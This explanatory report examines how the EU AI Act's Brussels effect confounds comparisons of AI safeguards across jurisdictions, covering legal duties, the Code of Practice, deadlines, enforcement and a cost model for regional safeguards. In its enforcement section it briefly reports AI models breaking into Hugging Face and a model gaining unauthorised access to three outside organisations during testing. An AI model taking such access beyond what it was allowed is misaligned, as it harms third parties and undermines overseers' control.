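# The Brussels effect as a confound when comparing AI safeguards across jurisdictions

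## What the Brussels effect is and how it distorts comparisons between countries

The Brussels effect is the spread of European Union rules beyond the EU, through companies' choices or other governments' laws. It complicates comparisons of AI safeguards between countries. Safeguards are measures meant to reduce harm from AI, such as risk evaluations, published safety frameworks and content labels. A safeguard in the United States or Japan may result from local law, a campaign, the developer's own judgement or EU law.

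OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, shows the difficulty. Its twenty pages describe how the US company behind ChatGPT checks its most capable models for dangerous abilities, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and when it will hold a model back. No US federal law required the document. Five days after publishing it, OpenAI was still proposing such a law, in a blueprint that the Institute for Security and Technology says would write the state rules of California, New York and Illinois into federal law. The lack of a federal requirement leaves open what led OpenAI to produce the framework.

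OpenAI (2026) ties its twenty-page framework to two sets of legal requirements. One is California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53). The other comes from the EU's AI Act of 2024, which regulates AI systems according to their risk and puts separate duties on providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, such as large language models, which can do many different tasks. GPAI providers can use the voluntary Code of Practice of July 2025 to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI's document serves as both the framework that California requires and the public summary called for in the Code. OpenAI also credits international and US risk-management standards, and a proposal by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models.

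Each candidate has some support. SB 53 requires every large frontier developer to publish a framework and, as METR explains, makes the commitments in it legally binding. But OpenAI (2023) published its first safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, before either law existed. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) dates the first voluntary policies to September 2023 and reports that sixteen companies promised one at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. OpenAI (2025) described its own framework as fulfilling voluntary commitments of this kind.

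Timing does not settle the matter either, because compliance deadlines were nearing in the US and the EU together. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that OpenAI and four other developers published fuller frameworks as those deadlines approached. OpenAI would very likely have had some safety framework without the EU, since it had one in 2023, but parts of the 2026 version seem to reflect EU rules. In it, OpenAI promises to consider every six months whether to update its reports on its most capable models, and takes one of the exemptions from an appendix to the Code.

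### Voluntary extension, imitation and obedience

The legal scholar Anu Bradford (2012) named the phenomenon in *The Brussels Effect* and argued that the EU could set rules for global markets without treaties or other nations' cooperation. In the de facto effect, companies apply EU rules outside the EU even though no law there requires it. In the de jure effect, governments outside the EU pass laws modelled on EU law.

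The first can lead to the second. Bradford (2014), in *Exporting Standards*, a shorter version of the original article, describes exporters that have already paid to meet EU standards and then lobby for the same standards at home, so that domestic rivals have to pay too. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, add three other routes: governments copy an EU law because they expect it to work, the EU promotes its rules in international bodies, or the EU uses trade conditions and other economic pressure.

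Both forms differ from direct legal reach, where EU law binds a company based elsewhere because it serves the EU market. OpenAI's Irish subsidiary, for example, provides the company's most capable models in the EU and is responsible for complying with the Code there. A de facto effect begins only where OpenAI voluntarily does for people outside the EU something that EU law requires it to do for people inside.

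Bradford's own examples sometimes blur the line between the Brussels effect and direct legal reach. One is the EU's emissions trading scheme as it applied to foreign airlines. On a flight from San Francisco to London, only nine percent of the emissions occur in EU airspace, yet the airline had to buy permits for the whole journey. Bradford treats this as a case of conduct that a company cannot divide between markets. For assigning causes, it looks more like direct legal reach, because the law itself covered the other 91 percent and the airline had no choice about whether to extend the rule.

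The same caution applies to some of the evidence on AI. The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* reports a Thomson Reuters Foundation analysis of almost 3,000 companies. Nearly half of those that cited the AI Act in their disclosures had headquarters outside the EU, and more of these were in the United States than in any other country. This is good evidence that companies outside the EU are paying attention to the Act, but weak evidence of a de facto effect, since a US company may cite the Act only because it sells in Europe and is bound by it there.

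### Bradford's five conditions

Bradford does not expect every EU rule to travel. The 2012 article and the 2020 book of the same name set out five conditions, which Patrin (2021), in *Anu Bradford, The Brussels Effect*, a review of the book, summarises along these lines:

1. Market size: the EU market must be large enough that foreign companies would rather adapt than leave.
2. Regulatory capacity: EU institutions must have the expertise to write workable rules and the power to punish companies that break them.
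3. Strict standards: the EU must want rules tougher than those elsewhere, because a company that meets the toughest rule usually meets the others as well.
4. Inelastic targets: the rules must apply to something that cannot move away to escape them. Consumers stay where they are, while capital can go to another financial centre.
5. Non-divisibility: the company must find it impossible, or not worth the money, to keep separate standards for separate markets.

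How much the EU market's size matters to a company depends on its EU exposure, meaning how much it stands to lose if it breaks EU rules or leaves the EU market. Bradford gives the example of an EU directive on recycling cars and limiting toxic metals in them. The directive changed the behaviour of Japanese and Korean manufacturers, who sold many cars in Europe, but had almost no influence on American manufacturers, who sold hardly any there.

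The first four conditions let the EU regulate foreign companies effectively within its own market, but, as Bradford stresses, they do not make the standard global. That depends on the fifth condition, which is met when a company has reason to use one standard everywhere. The reason can be legal. In 2001 the European Commission blocked General Electric's purchase of Honeywell, and the deal was abandoned worldwide although US authorities had cleared it, because two companies cannot merge in one jurisdiction and stay separate in another. It can also be technical, as when Google could not easily isolate the data it collected from Europeans. Often the reason is cost, as when Dow Chemical made all its production comply with EU chemicals law instead of running two production lines. In *The European Union in a globalised world*, an interview about the book, Bradford (2021) adds reputation, since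 some firms do not want to tell customers elsewhere that Europeans get better protection.

Companies treat markets differently when none of these reasons applies. Film distributors sold DVDs with regional codes for years, and employers give European staff the holidays that European law requires and offer less elsewhere. Technical barriers to separating markets may not last, because companies have an incentive to invent ways around them, as Bradford noted in 2014. This matters for AI because a developer that finds a global safeguard expensive has a strong incentive to look for a way to switch it off by location.

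Siegmann and Anderljung turn the conditions into two decisions. A company facing a new EU rule first decides whether to stay in the EU. If it stays, it decides whether to differentiate, meaning to give users in different jurisdictions different products, protections or terms. A de facto effect requires the company to stay and not differentiate. The absolute size of the EU market affects the first decision, while its size relative to other markets affects whether a separate non-EU version is worth the trouble. They also treat the spread of rules as a matter of degree, which fits AI better than a yes-or-no classification because a developer could run an EU-mandated test on a model it sells worldwide and still restrict a complaints procedure to Europeans.

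### Why the comparison goes wrong

Analysts cannot observe what would have happened if the EU had never passed the AI Act, so they judge what the Act achieved by comparing the EU with a similar country that has no such rule. If developers evaluate their models for dangerous abilities in the EU but not in the comparison country, that difference is a first estimate of the Act's effect.

The method assumes that the rule does not affect the comparison country. A drug trial relies on the same assumption about its two groups of patients, and fails if those who receive the drug share their pills with those who do not. When a rule in one jurisdiction causes a change in the jurisdiction it is being compared with, that change is called spillover, and it contaminates the comparison.

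Suppose EU law requires a certain risk evaluation, and a developer runs it once, on the single model that it sells everywhere. American users then benefit from the evaluation too. An analyst who measures the rule's effect by comparing the EU and US markets finds no difference, so the rule appears to have failed, even though it changed what the company does in both. This kind of spillover makes the EU's effect look too small.

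Another analyst might ask what American regulators, campaigners and developers have achieved without a federal statute. This analyst sees that US developers run the evaluation and that campaigners had been asking for it, and credits the campaign. The EU rule is a confound here, a cause left out of the comparison that makes the effect of local actors look larger than it is. Both analysts can work carefully from accurate data and still be wrong, and the size of their error depends on what share of the American adoption came from EU rules.

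Influence also runs towards the EU, so it would be a mistake to correct for the Brussels effect by giving the EU all the credit. Anthropic, another US developer, says that the safety frameworks in the EU Code build on its own Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic has an interest in saying so, but its policy does predate the Code by almost two years. If the claim is right, the Code drew on a Californian company's practice and then became a compliance standard for that company. Deducting everything that resembles the Code from the record of American developers would then remove work that they did themselves.

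Laws can also distort a comparison when one jurisdiction borrows them from another. Anthropic describes California's SB 53 as the first set of safety and transparency requirements in the United States for catastrophic risks from frontier AI. Some of the law's apparent effect is really the EU's if California's legislators took part of it from the EU, but not if they were responding independently to the same concerns. Siegmann and Anderljung acknowledge in a footnote that these two explanations are hard to tell apart.

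There are reasons to doubt that imitation is widespread. The think tank CEPA argues that governments outside the EU have adopted its language about trustworthy AI but, so far, not its rules. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, suggests that regulators facing an uncertain technology, including the EU's, watch one another and copy selectively, so no single jurisdiction sets the standard. Crum bases this forecast on the nature of AI and the text of the Act and does not measure the Act's influence, but the argument is still a useful caution against assuming that similar laws were modelled on the EU's.

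And sometimes the comparison is sound. If a company confines a safeguard to Europe, its American users remain a fair stand-in for what would have happened without the rule, at least as far as that company's own choices go. Contamination therefore has to be checked one safeguard at a time. An analyst who finds a safeguard outside the EU has these questions to answer, roughly in this order, since an early answer can make the later ones unnecessary:

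1. What did EU law require, of which companies, and from what date?
2. Could the company have confined the safeguard to Europe, and at what cost?
3. What did companies do outside Europe when they faced a similar choice under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on the handling of personal data?
4. Do developers' safety frameworks and policies follow EU rules in their content and timing, or did they come first?
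5. Do summaries of training data, and labels on AI-generated content, appear outside the EU as well?
6. When a company withheld a model or feature from the EU, was EU law the reason, and how easily did the company separate its markets?
7. Where another government's law resembles the AI Act, did its legislators take it from the EU or arrive at it themselves?
8. How much of the adoption outside the EU would have happened without EU rules?

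## Establishing what EU law required, of whom and from when

EU law can explain a company's safeguard only if the law required something similar of that company around the time the safeguard was adopted. This takes some checking because the AI Act puts different duties on different companies, the duties start on dates from February 2025 to August 2028, and EU legislators have already moved several of those dates.

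### Whom the Act binds

*Article 2*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets the AI Act's direct legal reach. It covers every provider that places a GPAI model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. A provider is a company that develops a model, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name. The article also covers organisations in the EU that use AI systems, and companies elsewhere if people in the EU use what their systems produce.

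Under the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines for GPAI providers, "placing on the market" includes offering a model through downloads, cloud services, apps with the model inside, and APIs, the interfaces through which other companies' software calls a model. A developer can become a provider in the EU without having any European customers. If a US developer supplies its model to a Japanese company, which builds it into a product and sells the product in Europe, the US developer generally counts as the model's provider, according to the law firm Freshfields. The exception is when the US developer has clearly excluded such use, in which case the Japanese company takes on the provider's duties. An analyst should therefore read the model's licence terms before deciding that EU law did not apply.

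The Commission's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP, the arithmetic steps a computer performs) and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Training a model with a billion parameters on a large dataset takes about that much, so the category includes many little-known models. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Most firms that adapt an existing model therefore have no GPAI duties of their own, and their safeguards need some other explanation.

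### What GPAI providers must do

The European Commission's *Article 53*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, lists four duties for GPAI providers:

1. Keep technical documentation on how they trained and tested the model and how it did in evaluations, and hand it on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises GPAI.
2. Give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do.
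3. Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to respect rightsholders who have opted out of text and data mining.
4. Publish a summary of the training content, using the AI Office's template.

Providers of free, open-source models are exempt from the first two duties in Article 53(1) unless the model poses systemic risk. Only the fourth duty requires providers to publish anything. A study that counts public documents can therefore miss most of what Article 53 changed inside a company.

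Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* defines this as risk that comes from a model's high-impact capabilities and significantly affects the EU market, through the model's reach or through harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a hundred times the general threshold. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that amount, or of learning that it will. The provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold as having systemic risk.

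Providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk must evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* includes adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave, in this duty. Providers must also assess and reduce systemic risks "at Union level", report serious incidents to the AI Office, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on against theft and attack. Article 55 does not require anyone to publish a safety framework. That expectation comes from the Code of Practice, a voluntary document attached to the AI Act, so an analyst who credits a published framework to the Act itself is misattributing it.

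### Who signed the Code of Practice

Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code, with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The Code's chapters on transparency and copyright give providers a way to meet Article 53. The third chapter, on safety and security, does the same for Article 55 and concerns only the few companies whose models pose systemic risk.

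*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, listed 21 full signatories in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign any of it. No major Chinese developer, such as DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot, was on the list.

The list of signatories changes, so an old copy can be wrong. Kroet (2025), reporting for Euronews, counted about 26 companies among the first to sign. The European Commission's page listed 28 full signatories in April 2026. By September, eight of those had left, all small or little-known, and one new signatory had joined.

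Companies that did not sign the Code must still obey the Act and show the Commission another adequate means of compliance. xAI must do this for transparency and copyright. Because Articles 53 and 55 bind both Meta and the signatories, comparing them can measure only what the Code adds to the law. Even that effect is hard to isolate, since companies chose whether to sign, and those already doing most of what the Code describes had the least to lose by signing.

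### Which date suits which test

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its obligations have started in stages since then, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The Act was originally meant to regulate only applications of AI, but policymakers decided to cover the underlying models after ChatGPT's launch in 2022 (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*).

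An amending law, the AI Omnibus, changed the timetable in 2026. The Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025, and according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, it took effect on 27 July 2026. Six days later, duties had been due to begin for high-risk systems, the Act's term for AI in sensitive uses such as hiring, education, credit and law enforcement. The National Law Review reports that the Omnibus moved this deadline for stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The Omnibus also postponed the duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products by a year, but it did not change the GPAI dates.

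| Date | What happened or takes effect | What an analyst can use it for |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act, aimed at AI applications | Early preparation by makers of high-risk systems |
| December 2023 | EU negotiators reach a political deal that includes GPAI duties | Anticipation of the model rules |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force | Little, since almost no duty applied yet |
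| February 2025 | Bans on eight practices, such as social scoring | Withdrawal of banned uses |
| 10 July 2025 | The Commission receives the final Code | Details in company policies that match the Code |
| 2 August 2025 | GPAI duties start for newly released models | Obedience to a binding duty |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission gains power to investigate and fine GPAI providers; transparency duties for AI-generated content start | Response to the threat of penalties; new labels |
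| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI that generates non-consensual intimate imagery or child abuse material; deadline for older generative systems to mark their output | Removal of such tools; labels on older systems |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for GPAI models released in the EU before 2 August 2025 | Comparison of older and newer models |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems start (originally 2 August 2026) | Safeguards in hiring, credit or education software |
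| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products start (originally 2 August 2027) | Safeguards in medical devices and similar products |

August 2025 is probably the most useful of these dates for GPAI models, because the same company may have released models before and after it. A developer that released one model in June 2025 and another in September had to publish a training-data summary for the second at once, but has until August 2027 for the first. If it published a summary only for the second, the EU deadline is a good explanation, since the company's attitude to openness was presumably the same in both months. Newer models tend to get fuller documentation anyway, so the inference is stronger if several developers made the same change at that time.

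An absence of change in late 2025 proves less, because the Commission had promised signatories a year of leniency, in which it would treat incomplete adoption of the Code as good faith. The duties already applied, but the Commission could not investigate breaches, order corrections or impose fines until August 2026, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. A company that ignored the Act in its first year may have been waiting to see whether anyone would enforce it.

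Companies also have reasons to act before a duty applies to them. Records of training data are hard to reconstruct later, so a developer has to start keeping them months before the release that will need them. The European Commission also encouraged early compliance. Its *AI Act* describes the AI Pact, a voluntary scheme inviting companies "from Europe and beyond" to meet key obligations ahead of time.

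Anticipation of EU law is a risky explanation, though, because it can fit almost anything a company did after 2021. One way to test it is to ask what the company could have known at the time. In 2021 no one had proposed duties for models, so companies could not have been preparing for them, and the first voluntary safety frameworks came out before the political deal of December 2023. Model developers could also have acted on the Code before its publication in July 2025, because they contributed to the drafting and already knew much of the content.

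For high-risk systems, the date companies expected matters more than the one that finally applied. Suppose a US vendor of hiring software introduced bias tests for all its customers in early 2026. The high-risk duties did not apply to it then and still do not, but it had spent well over a year planning for August 2026. Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) records that negotiators did not agree on the delay until 7 May. If vendors slowed this work for their American customers once they had more time, the EU deadline was probably driving it, whereas if they carried on, US state laws or customers' demands seem more likely causes.

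### One model usually serves the whole world

GPAI duties attach to the model, and a developer usually sells the same model everywhere. This changes how an analyst should read much of the evidence, because a risk evaluation under Article 55 also benefits users outside the EU, as does any retraining that follows from it. Similarly, a company required to protect a model from theft must protect it wherever its servers are.

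Copyright is the clearest case. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded Issue 8* (2024) explains that a developer placing a model on the EU market must have a copyright policy, wherever the model was trained. A company training a model in Texas for release in the EU must therefore plan for European opt-outs. If it leaves out a newspaper's articles because the newspaper opted out, they are also missing from the model that Texans use.

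Much of the worldwide change that people attribute to the Brussels effect is therefore a by-product of direct legal reach. The developer obeys a law that binds it, and people elsewhere share the result. EU law causes the safeguard in such cases, but they are poor evidence that the company would give Americans a protection it could easily withhold. The distinction between direct legal reach and the Brussels effect is slightly blurred, because a developer could in principle train a separate model for Europe, and declining to do so is a choice of the kind Siegmann and Anderljung describe, although developers of frontier models have almost no choice.

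Some duties, such as incident reporting, have no such by-product. Incident reports go to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities in the EU, so they don't help an American regulator unless someone passes them on.

A better test of voluntary extension would use a model that the developer does not offer in the EU. If the developer evaluates that model as thoroughly as the models it does offer there, compliance with EU law does not seem to be the reason.

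### Models never sold in the EU

Even this test can fail, because the Act may cover a model that no customer can buy. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) raised the question after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. OpenAI's technical report had found that a research model available only inside the company played the broadest confirmed role in the break-in.

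*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) is the fullest treatment of whether the Act covers models that only staff can use. It was written at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. The Act covers GPAI models once a company places them on the market, which it defines through supply for "use on the Union market" in the course of commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. Pistillo argues that a company's use of a model in its own business could meet that definition. Under a recital, one of the explanatory passages at the front of the Act, a model also counts as placed on the market if its provider builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. Companies nearly always do this with the models their staff use, because a model without tools or permissions is of little use.

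One serious objection is that the Act's definition of a GPAI model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before release. Another is that the Act exempts AI developed and put into service solely for scientific research. Pistillo reads this exemption narrowly, by analogy with the EU's chemicals law, which separates small-scale laboratory research from research aimed at products. This reading would exempt a model built to study deception in the laboratory, but not one that helps to build the next commercial model. But Pistillo also mentions the GDPR, under which "scientific research" should be read broadly to include technological development and privately funded work. That would make the exemption much wider.

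The same recital excludes models used only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) notes that this exclusion does not cover models with systemic risk, which likely include the most capable internal models.

The argument is fairly strong for a model that engineers in a developer's Dublin office use every day. It is much weaker for one used only by a team in San Francisco, because the Act requires some link to the EU. Pistillo concedes that nobody yet knows how courts will interpret "on the Union market", which only the EU's Court of Justice can settle. Until it does, safeguards on internal models are better credited to California, since SB 53 expressly requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use. There is less uncertainty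 about a model intended for the EU market, because Article 55 and the Code call for providers to assess systemic risk throughout development, including before release.

### Enforcement up to December 2026

The Commission first used its new powers in late August 2026. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models how they protect them from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. It also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules, including developers that had not published the training-data form. A company that ignores such a request receives a second one and then risks a fine. The Commission can also evaluate models itself, order specific measures and, as a last resort, fine a company up to 3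 percent of its annual turnover. In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier added that it could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

In October the Commission sent questions to OpenAI about the Hugging Face break-in and to Anthropic about a model that had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing a Euronews report, adds that the AI Office had found that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient.

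The Commission asked more questions in November, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It wanted to know how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the two companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

The Commission could open formal investigations in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). As of 6 December, the Commission said it had only requested information and was assessing the replies. Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents, because both happened during tests and the Act exempts research. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still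 count as a failure of risk assessment.

So far, developers have been responding to the prospect of penalties, which some may think unlikely. The AI Office has limited staff, and Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, told Bertuzzi that the US administration might treat enforcement as an attack on American commercial interests. A company that expects the US government to protect it has less EU exposure than the 3 percent figure suggests.

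The Commission's questions about the incidents give analysts some new dates to work with. Any change OpenAI or Anthropic made before October 2026 to how it isolates models during tests was not a response to those questions. A later change could be, but the incidents alone had already given both companies a strong reason to act.

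## Judging which safeguards a company can confine to Europe

When an EU rule takes effect, a company can comply everywhere, comply only in the EU, leave the EU, or stay without complying. Complying everywhere causes spillover, while complying only in the EU keeps comparisons between countries valid. If the company leaves, people in the EU lose the product and nobody gets the safeguard. If it stays and ignores the rule, the safeguard is missing both inside and outside the EU, and an analyst may conclude that the rule is useless when nobody has enforced it.

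Siegmann and Anderljung note that weak enforcement undermines the de facto effect, because a company that ignores EU rules in Europe has no compliance measures to extend to other markets. Some companies may have ignored the rules before the Commission could impose fines. A company can also respond differently to different duties, so the analyst has to judge each safeguard separately.

### The cost rule

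A company that stays and obeys will comply everywhere if running two versions costs more than extending the EU version. Siegmann and Anderljung set this out as a comparison of the profits a company would make outside the EU under each option. Slightly simplified, the company extends the safeguard when:

*duplication costs + cost of telling customers apart > running costs outside the EU + sales lost outside the EU*

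Duplication costs come from building, testing and documenting a second version. Running costs are those that grow with the number of users, such as pay for staff who review conversations. Sales fall if customers outside Europe like the EU version less, though they could also rise. The cost of developing the safeguard for Europe doesn't affect the comparison, because the company has to pay it either way.

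In an invented example, a US developer has 100 million users in the EU and 400 million elsewhere. A new EU rule requires it to train its chatbot differently and have staff check a sample of conversations. Developing these safeguards costs €20 million whether or not the company extends them beyond the EU. Extending them would cost €50 million a year, made up of €40 million for the checks, at €0.10 per user, and an expected €10 million in lost sales because the new version is slower. Training and testing a separate version for the rest of the world would cost €80 million a year. The company therefore applies the safeguards everywhere and saves €30 million a year.

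If engineers then find that they can add the safeguard after training, as a filter they switch on by country, the cost of a second version falls from €80 million to €5 million. Extending the safeguard beyond Europe still costs €50 million, so the company confines it to Europe and saves €45 million. Americans lose the protection even though the law, the cost of obeying it in Europe and customers' tastes have not changed. Better engineering alone can therefore make an estimate of the EU's influence out of date.

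The €20 million does affect whether the company stays in Europe. Added to the €10 million for checks on European users, it brings the cost of compliance to €30 million in the first year, and the company would consider leaving if its European business earned less than that.

Differences between real companies would change these figures. A larger market outside the EU raises the cost of extending a safeguard, but the cost of developing a second version stays about the same. A company that already makes regional versions has paid much of the duplication cost. Siegmann and Anderljung expected that companies could tell customers apart cheaply, since a good-faith check of a user's internet address or app store would probably be enough, but strict enforcement would make mistakes expensive and the checks more elaborate.

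The Act also covers systems whose output is "used" in the EU, and *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026) lists the meaning of that word among the questions still open. A company that keeps a version with looser safeguards for Americans therefore can't be sure that the Act doesn't apply to it if an American client sends the results to Paris.

### What forecasters expected to spread

Siegmann and Anderljung applied their framework to the Commission's draft of April 2021, which contained no duties for GPAI models. Their most useful idea for AI is "early forking", which means splitting a product into two versions early in development. Developers collect data, train a model, adjust it, test it and add an interface, and they can split the product at any of these stages. The earlier they split it, the more work they do twice. A rule about training data forces a split near the beginning, but developers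 can comply with a rule about what appears on the screen by splitting at the very end. Tesla made a late split to meet rules on driver assistance, using a software update to reduce Autopilot's functions in Europe and leaving its cars elsewhere unchanged.

On this basis they thought that requirements for documentation, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity were reasonably likely to spread, because much of the cost is incurred only once and few foreign customers would object to the result. They were less sure about human oversight, which may need extra staff for every additional market. They expected data-quality rules to spread too, unless regulators read them as requiring European training data, which would force companies to build separate models.

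The type of product mattered as much as the type of rule. Makers of medical devices usually sell one device worldwide and would have to repeat expensive safety studies for a second. Credit scoring is a national or regional business, and many of the other high-risk uses are by governments. For large general-purpose models, a Brussels effect seemed likely in some cases, depending on whether the final Act covered them and whether compliance would require changes to the first stage of training.

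The final Act covers them. But most of the 2022 forecast concerned high-risk systems, and the Act's requirements for those systems have not yet taken effect, so the forecast remains largely untested. In August 2025, Crum judged that it was too soon to evaluate the Act's global effect.

Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, also written in 2022, gave a more cautious forecast that distinguished platforms from local software. LinkedIn runs on one network of users, so changes to its job recommendations would affect everyone. A vendor that builds different hiring models for different employers and countries would probably apply the Act's rules only to its European models, because software is easier to vary than a production line. A frontier model is like LinkedIn in this respect, but many products that other companies build on it are more like the hiring software.

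The Center for AI Policy's *The EU AI Act and Brussels Effect* (2024) came out twelve days after the Act entered into force, so it could cover the GPAI duties. It predicted that large American companies would stay in the EU and mostly comply at home too. Many of the duties concern work done before or during training, so a company that wanted to avoid them in America would have to train its model twice. Skipping incident tracking or security standards outside the EU might save a little, but probably not enough to justify running separate processes. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, made a similar argument about the Code. Training a model above the systemic-risk threshold costs so much that developers are unlikely to train a second one just to avoid following EU rules in other countries.

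The Center for AI Policy allowed one exception. Companies might prefer separate products for separate markets if evaluations delayed launches, though it called this incentive tenuous. The incentive looks stronger than that, because a company can release a model in the United States immediately and release the same model in the EU when the tests are finished. This avoids the cost of a second training run, on which the whole forecast depends.

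The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lets a signatory send the AI Office its full report on a model up to 15 business days late, if the Office believes the company is acting in good faith and receives an interim report immediately. The signatory must still finish the risk assessment before the EU release. Slow tests could therefore delay a European launch, though paperwork alone should seldom do so.

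### Ranking the layers of an AI product

Applied to the duties in the final Act and the Code, the cost rule gives roughly this order, from the hardest layer to confine to the easiest:

| Layer | Can a company confine it to the EU? | Expected spillover |
|---|---|---|
| Security of model weights | Hardly, since a thief needs only one copy | Very high |
| Training data | Only by training or retraining another model | High, unless courts limit the copyright duty |
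| Pre-release evaluation | It can delay the tests for other markets but cannot confine what it learns | High, sometimes late |
| Public documents | It can choose which models to cover but not who reads about them | High for models sold in both markets |
| Trained refusals | Yes, with a second adjusted version | Moderate; low if a filter does the same job |
| Interface labels | Yes, cheaply | Uncertain, because extending them is cheap too |
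| Features | Yes, with a software switch | Low |
| Terms of service | Yes, by drafting a regional version | Low |
| Documents sent to regulators | Yes, entirely | None directly, some through the work behind them |

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who steals a copy of them has the model. Securing only the copies on European servers would therefore leave the model open to theft elsewhere, so spillover is nearly complete for any model sold in both markets. The EU may be responsible for little of this security, however, because developers have commercial reasons to protect something so expensive. The Code also exempts a model from its security duties if it is less capable than one that anybody can download.

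With training data, the legal position may matter more than the engineering. Copyright law normally applies where an activity takes place. The legal scholar João Pedro Quintais argues in MLex's *If EU copyright and AI rules conflict over territoriality* (2025) that a developer training a model abroad does not have to follow EU copyright rules on opt-outs, even though the AI Act makes respecting them a practical condition of entering the market. According to Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Copyright, the AI Act and extraterritoriality* (2024), the Act's cross-border provision refers explicitly to opt-outs. If courts nevertheless accepted Quintais's argument, a company could ignore European opt-outs while training in Texas and sell the same model in Europe and the United States. The spillover from the EU rule would then disappear, and the company would not have to pay for a second model.

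For now, the Code's signatories must respect signals such as robots.txt, a file that lists pages web crawlers should not visit, and avoid websites flagged for copyright infringement, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The Center for AI Policy expected companies to honour opt-outs outside the EU too, partly because they were already signing deals with media companies. The EU may therefore not be responsible for all of the restraint.

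A company cannot confine to Europe what it learns from evaluating a model for the EU. Siegmann and Anderljung suggest that a company which finds a fault in its European product may feel obliged to fix it worldwide, since an American court could ask why it ignored a known problem. They add, more speculatively, that the same worry could lead a company to make its products differ, so that a fault in one is not evidence of a fault in the other. Launching in the US first weakens this spillover but does not end it. Americans may use a model for some weeks before the full EU assessment is complete, but the Code also calls for lighter tests throughout development, and some of these will come before any launch.

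Samwald and colleagues list several ways to stop a model from helping with dangerous requests, including training it to refuse, filtering its inputs and outputs, and limiting access to vetted users. All of them can fulfil the same duty, but some are easier to confine to Europe than others. Training two sets of refusals is far cheaper than training two models from scratch, although each version then needs its own tests. A filter runs outside the model, so it can vary with the user's location. An analyst who sees a chatbot refuse a request therefore needs to know which method the developer used.

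In January 2026, Elon Musk's platform X made one change to its chatbot, Grok, for all users and another only in certain jurisdictions. DW reports that X stopped the Grok account from editing images of real people to put them in revealing clothing for any user, but blocked the generation of such images only where it was illegal. According to *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal* (Kurtenbach, 2026), this followed a worldwide backlash, with bans and warnings from some governments. The case is poor evidence of a Brussels effect because several governments were pressing X at once, but it shows that a company can limit what a model produces country by country.

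Americans can read any public document that a developer posts for Europeans, and hiding it from them would make little sense. The developer can still limit what the document covers by leaving out models it doesn't sell in the EU. The Code may also require it to publish little. According to CSET, the Code requires public summaries of safety frameworks and model reports only when a model could pose more risk than those already on the EU market, and then only as far as publication helps to assess or reduce the risk. A developer that publishes its whole framework is therefore doing more than the Code requires, and something else, possibly California's SB 53, has to explain the difference.

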